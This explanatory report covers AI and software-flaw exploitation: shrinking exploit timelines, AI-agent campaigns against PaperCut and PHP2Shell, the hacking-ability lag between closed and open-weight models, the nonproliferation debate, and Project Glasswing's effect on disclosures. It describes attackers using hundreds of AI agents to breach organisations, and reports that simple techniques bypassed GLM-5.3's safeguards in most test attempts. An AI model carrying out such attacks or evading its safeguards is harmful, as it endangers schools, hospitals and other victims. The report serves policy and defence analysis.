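According to the Clock's own figures, 91% of the fall in the time from disclosure to exploitation had already happened for flaws from 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 99% for flaws from 2023. In April 2024, researchers first showed an AI agent exploiting a set of real, published flaws. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the agent exploited 87% of the 15 flaws when it had their descriptions and 7% when it did not. Mayoral-Vilches believes that AI agents have made the European Union's product security law obsolete, but agrees that the interval was shrinking before they arrived.

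Changes in record-keeping probably account for part of the earlier fall. VulnCheck links a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to companies that began issuing many more CVE numbers for plugins for WordPress, a popular website program. Google's separate count of zero-days is another reason for doubt, because it shows no upward trend. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Over the same years, the Clock's number of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure rose from 212 to 298, then fell to 261. That count includes flaws that a catalogue listed on the day of disclosure, so some of its rise may reflect faster cataloguing.

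The median delay was already down to 5.3 days for 2023, so it had little room to fall when capable agents appeared. AI's effect should be clearer in how many flaws attackers use soon after disclosure and how many victims they reach with each.

The rise that Google found in 2026 is the best evidence of such an effect. Its researchers attribute the increase to rapid attacks on known flaws rather than a surge in zero-days. They say "it is possible" that attackers are using AI to work out exploits from published fixes and announcements, but don't estimate how much of the increase this explains. One of their examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which one group of attackers was using within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. A security company's AI agent had found the flaw, but that isn't evidence that the attackers used AI, and similar rushes happened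 before AI.

In May 2026 Google also reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably prevented this. The Clock's median had fallen below a day two years earlier.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's finding that AI-discovered flaws were more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Both findings can be true, because defenders may repair the more dangerous flaws before anyone attacks them, particularly when defenders get the best models early. Both companies sell security products, but VulnCheck is sceptical that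 customers should be alarmed, while Google draws the opposite conclusion.

AI therefore explains very little of the fall in the delay up to 2023. It probably contributed to the quicker use of known flaws in 2026, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. It may also hurt defenders by giving them more work. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and security teams must decide which matter.

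### Hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut

According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, on 31 August 2026 an attacker who probably spoke Russian used AI to develop, test and use exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program for tracking and charging for printing in organisations. GreyNoise, which runs decoy systems to observe attackers, had been following malicious activity from the same internet address since early July.

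An attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut software, breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign reached at least 440 servers in 48 countries. The servers belonged to 395 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*), and nearly half of them had links to education (Ticong, 2026, *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*).

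The 26 seconds are the time between victims, not the time to exploit. *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (Ahmed, 2026) describes both flaws as zero-days. If that is right, the time to exploit was negative and no school could have installed a fix in time, though schools could still have kept their print servers off the open internet.

The agents may have helped mainly by supplying labour, since a single attacker could pursue hundreds of break-ins at once. Speed alone doesn't show what they added, because WannaCry spread to far more computers in a day without any AI. The damage depends on what the attacker then stole, sold or disabled, so the number of servers is a poor measure of it.

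### The PHP flaws attacked before their fix

Seven weeks later, attackers targeted two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Security researchers called the pair PHP2Shell. Details leaked before the developers released a fix on 21 October 2026. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws from 17 October, four days before the fix.

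Other observers recorded the first activity at different times. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reports that the company first saw an attempt about 16 hours before the fix. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports related scanning a few hours before publication, but no successful attack on one of the company's decoys until a week later. Coker reports that Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security firm Symantec, said the first reported attempts came 19 minutes after disclosure.

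| Possible end date for the PHP flaws | Date in October 2026 | Time from publication of the CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt that Amazon saw | 17 | 4 days before |
| First attempt that OffSeq saw | 20 | 16 hours before |
| First related activity that GreyNoise saw | 21 | 5 hours before |
| First reported attempts, according to O'Brien | 21 | 19 minutes after |
| CISA's catalogue listing | 26 | 5 days after |
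| First success against a GreyNoise decoy | 28 | 6.6 days after |

Each row gives a defensible date for "first exploitation", but the lag ranges from minus four days to nearly seven. An analyst who relies on CISA's catalogue would record a lag of five days for flaws that attackers had tried to exploit before anyone could fix them.

The number of attempted attacks was also a poor measure of harm. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the fix came out, and *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the number of attempts in the millions. By 28 October, GreyNoise had logged 209,276 attempts on its own decoys, two of which succeeded. Late that month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described successful attacks as real but not widespread.

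*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and reached a network with ties to the US government. In terms of the formula at the start, the number of attempts was enormous and the share that succeeded was tiny, but a success against a government network may do far more harm than one against an ordinary website. The total harm could also grow, because the flaws affect versions of PHP going back to 5.4 and many servers run outdated versions.

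### Can scheduled updates and embargoes survive?

Many organisations install updates monthly, which gives staff time to test them and plan for downtime. O'Brien thinks this is no longer tenable and that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". He advises them to assume that attackers will get in and to measure how quickly they can limit the damage. He also recommends blocking unapproved programs, giving each account and AI agent as little access as possible, and inspecting data before it leaves a device. Symantec sells tools for this work, but NotPetya's spread through fully updated machines supports the advice.

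Faster updates would still prevent many attacks. A Google analysis quoted by StackHawk (2026) looked at flaws that attackers first used after disclosure. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the fix, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. An organisation that installed every fix a month after its release would therefore be exposed when attacks began on 56% of these flaws, compared with 29% if it installed them after a week. Even same-day installation would leave some exposure, and it would not prevent zero-day attacks.

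Hospitals and schools can't treat 10,000 flaws a month as emergencies, and they don't need to, because attackers exploit few of them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 published. CISA now advises US agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, based on signs such as known attacks and exposure to the internet. The rest can wait for the usual schedule. This works only if staff can tell which flaws are urgent, but Mayoral-Vilches finds that two widely used scores for ranking flaws have become worse guides to what attackers do.

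An organisation also needs people who can act when a warning comes. In September 2026, AI agents carried out part of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group of volunteers who report flaws. According to Symantec, detection took 19 minutes, but the response began only 19 hours later and containment took another nine hours. Staff on call overnight might have saved most of a day, whereas faster detection would have saved at most 19 minutes.

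The argument over embargoes concerns the days before disclosure. When someone reports a flaw in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, the maintainers usually keep it secret among a few people until a fix is ready, which is called an embargo. But the fix often reveals the flaw. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Pocevolve*, examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on GitHub and found that 97.1% of the fixes had appeared in the public code before disclosure, by a median of 18 days. Anyone watching the code could have noticed the change before most users knew they needed to update.

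For a long time, the work needed to spot and understand such changes partly protected users. AI reduces that work. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy's AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the public fix existed. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Madhavapeddy concludes that current embargoes appear incompatible with discovery at this speed. The PHP leak suggests the same, since attempts began while the fix was still in preparation.

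But an embargo that leaks can still protect most users. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study of 18 zero-days, based on data from 11 million computers, in which the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. The PHP flaws followed a similar pattern, with scattered attempts before 21 October and mass activity after. Ending embargoes would let every attacker start before the fix was ready.

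Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and having network companies block attacks on sites that haven't updated. Private development would close the 18-day gap if maintainers published the fix and the warning together, but fewer outsiders could check the fix for mistakes. Continuous releases help only users who install them, and the operators of many servers running old versions of PHP have ignored updates for years. Blocking attacks in the network would protect those servers too, if the companies learn of the flaw before the attackers do.

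## How long advanced AI capabilities stay out of general reach

Defenders may get months to prepare for the misuse of a new AI capability, whereas users of PaperCut and PHP had almost no time to prepare for attacks. The most capable models usually appear first behind an interface that the developer controls, and an open-weight model of similar ability follows later. Researchers in 2026 put this lag at two to eight months, depending on what they measured. Policy researchers disagree about whether governments should try to keep the most dangerous abilities out of general reach permanently, or accept that these abilities will spread and use the lag to prepare.

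### Why restriction only buys time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues for using the months before a dangerous capability becomes widely available to prepare for it. Toner accepts that AI is getting better at programming and scientific research, which could make it much easier to attack a power grid or create a new biological weapon. Toner also accepts that enough people want to do such things that some will try, that society can't reliably stop them at present, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. Many people conclude that the only safe course is to keep such models out of wide circulation indefinitely. Toner rejects that conclusion because of how costs change.

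Training the world's best model gets more expensive over time, but matching an earlier model's abilities gets much cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Policies aimed at the frontier can therefore focus on a few companies with enormous data centres, while those aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, have to cover more and more developers. This is because the ability becomes cheaper to develop without becoming less dangerous.

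OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the general capability index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

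Nuclear weapons have been easier to restrict because they still require enriched uranium. Toner imagines a world in which the amount needed keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

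Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer to strengthen defences. Governments could teach the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect and help them change their security practices. Software companies could build the newest models into security products before criminals have equivalent models. Toner, who is not a security specialist, offers these as illustrations and stresses that such projects would need to be large and urgent.

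Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, an approach Toner supports. Evaluators can make the buffer start earlier by predicting a dangerous ability before any model has it. Toner believed that tests of how much AI helps novices with biology had already provided such a warning by 2025.

### The dispute over nonproliferation

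The plan that Toner criticises comes from a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. As Toner describes it, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' parameters against theft, and technical safeguards would make the models less likely to help with an attack. The aim is to keep malicious people from ever getting a model they could use to cause a catastrophe.

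This plan is most persuasive for irreparable harms. If one success could kill a million people, a defence that stops 90% of attempts isn't good enough, and preventing the attempts justifies large sacrifices. Toner agrees that anyone who wants to prevent access indefinitely has few other options. But the plan has to keep working as costs fall, so controls that start with a few data centres would eventually have to cover ordinary computers.

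The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restriction more strongly than Toner does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restriction makes society more fragile. If safety depends on a few companies keeping their models secret, one leak or one cheaper training method can remove that protection. If most software relies on the same few models, a weakness in one of them exposes all the software built on it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

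They would rather put defences where an attack takes effect. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for example, work whether a terrorist got instructions from an AI model or a website. They also recommend cautiously promoting open models so that defenders everywhere can use them. Toner would delay such releases for a while.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), draws on the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years and have been free to download, but they came to be used mainly for defense because software makers used them too. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier changes in computer security were painful, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites. They also accept that a short delay can help defenders, but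 estimate that restricting access gives them a few months at most.

The follow-up essay acknowledges that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and it calls the US government's efforts so far "underwhelming". WannaCry gives further reason for doubt, since it disrupted English hospitals that had had 59 days to install a free update. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, whereas a hospital first has to find the money, test the changes and train its staff.

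Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, particularly if several new threats arrive within a few years amid economic and political turmoil. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks very fast progress is likely. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes their claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in capabilities.

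People disagree less about policy than the public debate suggests. Toner reports that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want open releases delayed by a year or two and the best models protected from theft, which is much the same as what Toner wants. Whether such a delay is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how long advanced capabilities would stay out of general reach without it.

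### Measuring the lag in hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well.

One test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program operates without its source code. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a leading closed model released five months before it.

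The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model from seven months earlier, so it lagged by more than seven months on this test. AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek.

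AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but the newer estimate rests on two models. AISI also treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. The simulated networks had no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how they would do against a well-defended company.

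AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic makes Mythos and competes with Z.ai, but other tests also found that GLM-5.3 was very capable.

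Epoch AI combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score. According to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, most of these benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In December, AISI returned to the question with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 from June. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the gap was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has increased.

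### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they stop counting on different days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of AI capability. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the first closed model to match it had been out for 64 days. Counting to 3 December instead gives a lag of 93 days.

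The 64-day figure is the better measure of the adaptation buffer because it is the time defenders had before anyone could download a model that good. The 93-day figure is how far behind the best open-weight model is today. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops.

Epoch's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 may also be a current gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the finding as comparing "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months ago. If Epoch counted back from October, the lag was about two months shorter when GLM-5.3 came out in August, which would put it within AISI's range.

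The average lag between closed and open-weight models depends on how strict the comparison is. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its general index and found the most recent leading closed model that was not clearly better than it. The average lag was four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average rose to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen and companies keep some of their best models private.

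A model can also be close to the frontier in general capability but far behind in hacking. Raschka puts Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July 2026, 95 days behind on the general index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind in general capability than in hacking. CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind overall, while AISI placed it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

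Even within hacking, the gap between models depends on the skill. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower on a test of building exploits (54.4% to 78%). A criminal generally needs both skills, so a model's weaker skill matters more.

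| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Counted up to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Release | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a simulated network | Release | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | About 15 hacking benchmarks | Probably October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on better-defended networks | Release of weights | About 5 months |
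| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Release of weights | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day | General index | Each day, January to May 2026 | 4 or 6 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall capability | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |

The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models depends on both the lag in months and the pace of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. Open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. If progress sped up, the same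 4.4-month lag would mean a larger difference in ability.

It is also hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate from 2024 of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. But Raschka's method gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from the same year, and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025. On Epoch's general index, the lag averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025, then four months in early 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every period by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The lag in hacking seems to have shortened since 2025, but there is no clear sign that the general lag has.

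### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Lower training costs let more developers catch up, and more people can run the models they release if those models are cheap to use. In AISI's tests, one run of the long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' listed prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

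Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation passes on only the abilities that appear in those answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. The explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, filters on a closed model block some criminal requests and also slow the spread of hacking skill to open-weight models. The protection didn't last long in this case, since Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 within months.

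Limits on chip exports make it harder for foreign companies to build the largest data centres. Toner thinks they can reduce the number of developers at the frontier but are useless for stopping someone who wants to run eight chips in a basement. Export limits could still lengthen the buffer by slowing the Chinese companies that make most of the leading open-weight models. According to Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese open-weight model disappeared and nothing else changed, the current gap would grow by at most 84 days.

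Developers can also delay releasing the weights. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety tests and security work. Two weeks is short compared with the time hospitals take to install updates, and the delay seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

A developer could also leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data, or try to remove the model's ability to carry them out after training. A model that never learned a skill is probably harder to misuse than one trained to refuse to use it, because users can often remove a refusal easily. But anyone with the weights and suitable data can train the model further to add the skill. Defenders also lose the skill, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor oppose removing dual-use abilities. One company's restraint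 also does little if a rival publishes a similar model without the same precautions. Özcan and colleagues propose requiring every developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing its weights, but they found no common standard for what counts as safe enough.

Companies sometimes have a powerful model for months before the public knows of it. This makes the true lag longer than the measured one, but the extra time helps defenders only if they hear about the model or can use it. For example, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

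### When the buffer ends and when misuse begins

All these figures measure when a capability becomes generally available, and misuse can start before or after that. For example, the AI-built zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 came at least three months before GLM-5.3. Criminals don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can bypass a closed model's safeguards or steal an account from someone with access.

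Misuse can also come later than the tests suggest. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox web browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read a victim's files and stolen their saved passwords just by getting them to load a web page. The experiment shows that criminals could have built such exploits, but not whether any had.

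A rise in reported flaws is also a poor measure of misuse. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes many serious disclosures in October 2026, including the PHP flaws, which some people took as the moment AI's risks to computer security became real. Lambert's best guess is that much of the increase came from more people working to find and repair flaws. To tell misuse from repair, investigators would need to know which model an attacker used, but an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer leaves no records with its developer. Mozilla could protect Firefox users without that information by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

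## Project Glasswing: early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. This programme, Project Glasswing, is the first large, deliberate attempt to use an adaptation buffer for defence. The companies with access now disclose far more flaws than before. But maintainers of open-source software have fixed only a small share of the flaws the model found in their code, and there is no sign yet that attackers have fewer flaws to use.

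### Who had access, and for how long

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other, unnamed organisations access to the model. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

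The flaws the model found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Companies in China and Russia could not take part, because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers, who are often paid for each flaw they find in other companies' software, did not get access either. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards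 strong enough for a general release.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this came less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that under the new safeguards, Fable 5 would not carry out cybersecurity tasks, and a weaker model answered such requests instead. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

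Later in June, the US government used export controls to suspend access to both models, which also cut defenders off from the newest one. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back by 1 July. In September, Anthropic again released two versions, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners only, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing membership with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

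Fable 5 did little to end the defenders' lead because its safeguards blocked the relevant ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 did more to end it in August, because it could build complete exploits and anyone could run it. The launch partners had been using Mythos Preview since March, which gave them a lead of about five months, while the organisations that joined in June had about two months.

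### How to measure a head start

The most detailed evidence on the programme's effects comes from Mosk (2026), *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which covers 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Mosk measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with access to Mythos than at firms without it. Comparing only disclosures before and after Mythos would exaggerate its effect if companies were going to disclose more flaws in 2026 anyway.

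The main comparison is between 13 Glasswing firms and 267 Chinese firms, over the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The Glasswing firms are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and could not get the model at any point.

The Chinese firms had other AI tools, so the study estimates the advantage of Mythos Preview over weaker AI, which is smaller than its advantage over no AI. On a test of building exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models at the time, scored 21.4.

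Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. They are smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they can share abroad. If the authorities had started holding back more flaws in April 2026, that alone would have made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk found no sign of this. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share published by independent bodies, which don't need the Chinese company's cooperation, barely changed. But public data can't reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

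As a check, Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June. Oracle's disclosures, for instance, averaged 28 a month before the launch and 719 a month from June to September.

### More flaws disclosed, with no delay in fixing them

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. Each Glasswing firm had disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this means about 36 more a month. The increase included serious flaws. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the typical flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that attackers can exploit over a network without an account or any help from the victim roughly doubled.

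The estimated effect depends on the method. The 120% estimate weights every firm equally, and giving more weight to the largest firms raises it to about 210%. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms gives only about 40%, but it covers just two months of access, and the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in those months.

The increase linked to Mythos falls to about 63% after adjusting for Claude Opus 4.6, an ordinary Anthropic model from February 2026 that Chinese firms also couldn't use. Access very probably did raise disclosures, because all these estimates show an increase and repeating the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier shows no effect. It is less certain that disclosures more than doubled.

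The dates suggest that the flaws were newly found, rather than old ones the companies already knew about. Companies reserve a CVE number when they accept a report or confirm a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per company to 32, which accounts for about a third of the total increase.

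Extra discoveries could also have overwhelmed the engineers who write the fixes. To check, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software companies and records when each fix comes out. The Glasswing firms fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Organisations that distribute versions of the Linux operating system also passed on the firms' fixes as fast as before, typically within a day.

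Both measures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, so they would miss a growing backlog of unfixed ones. Such a backlog probably exists. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk's estimate for the 13 firms implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the flaws found had not yet been fixed.

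Outside researchers changed where they searched for flaws after the launch. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found flaws in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code then reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected, based on a comparison with researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were no more likely to stop work. This could spread some of the benefit to companies without access, because experienced researchers now spend more time on their software.

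The spillover is small, though. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code each found, on average, about one fewer flaw every two years. Part of this decline may have begun before the launch. Overall, outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, and most came from people with no recorded finds in 2024.

### Whether attackers had fewer flaws to use

Attackers did not have Mythos Preview, but they could learn where to look from every published disclosure. Many users install fixes late, so doubling the number of disclosures could have caused more attacks. To give every flaw the same time to be exploited, Mosk counted only exploitation within a month of disclosure. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws exploited in that month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, about two thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%.

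The share of flaws exploited can fall without a drop in attacks. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, and that number stayed about the same afterwards. If the number exploited is constant, the share falls by 40% when disclosures rise by two thirds, and by two thirds when disclosures triple. The firms' disclosures had risen by at least two thirds by May, and averaged about four times their earlier level over the period after the launch. The rise in disclosures can therefore explain most or all of the fall in the share. Mosk agrees that the lower share "reflects dilution".

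The fall was concentrated in zero-days. Their share of the Glasswing firms' flaws fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The number of zero-days didn't fall, as it should have if defenders were finding flaws before attackers could. Companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas flaws found by searching code are usually not being attacked, so adding many of them lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

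Mosk argues that it may be too early to see a fall in the number. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the programme began. The Glasswing firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within half a year. The lack of a fall is therefore weak evidence against the programme, and the falling share is also only weak evidence in its favour.

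The counts give some reassurance about the risk of publishing so many flaws. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes a score that predicts how likely each flaw is to be exploited, and the new flaws scored about the same as the old ones. Researchers also published exploit code for them at about the usual rate. If attackers had used the extra flaws as often as the earlier ones, the monthly count would have risen from 6.5 to about 11. It did not rise measurably, although numbers this small can rule out a doubling but not a moderate change.

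One explanation is that attackers have limited time and pick the most profitable flaws, so a longer list of flaws doesn't lead to more attacks. Their limited time would offer less protection if AI agents did the work for them, as in the PaperCut attack.

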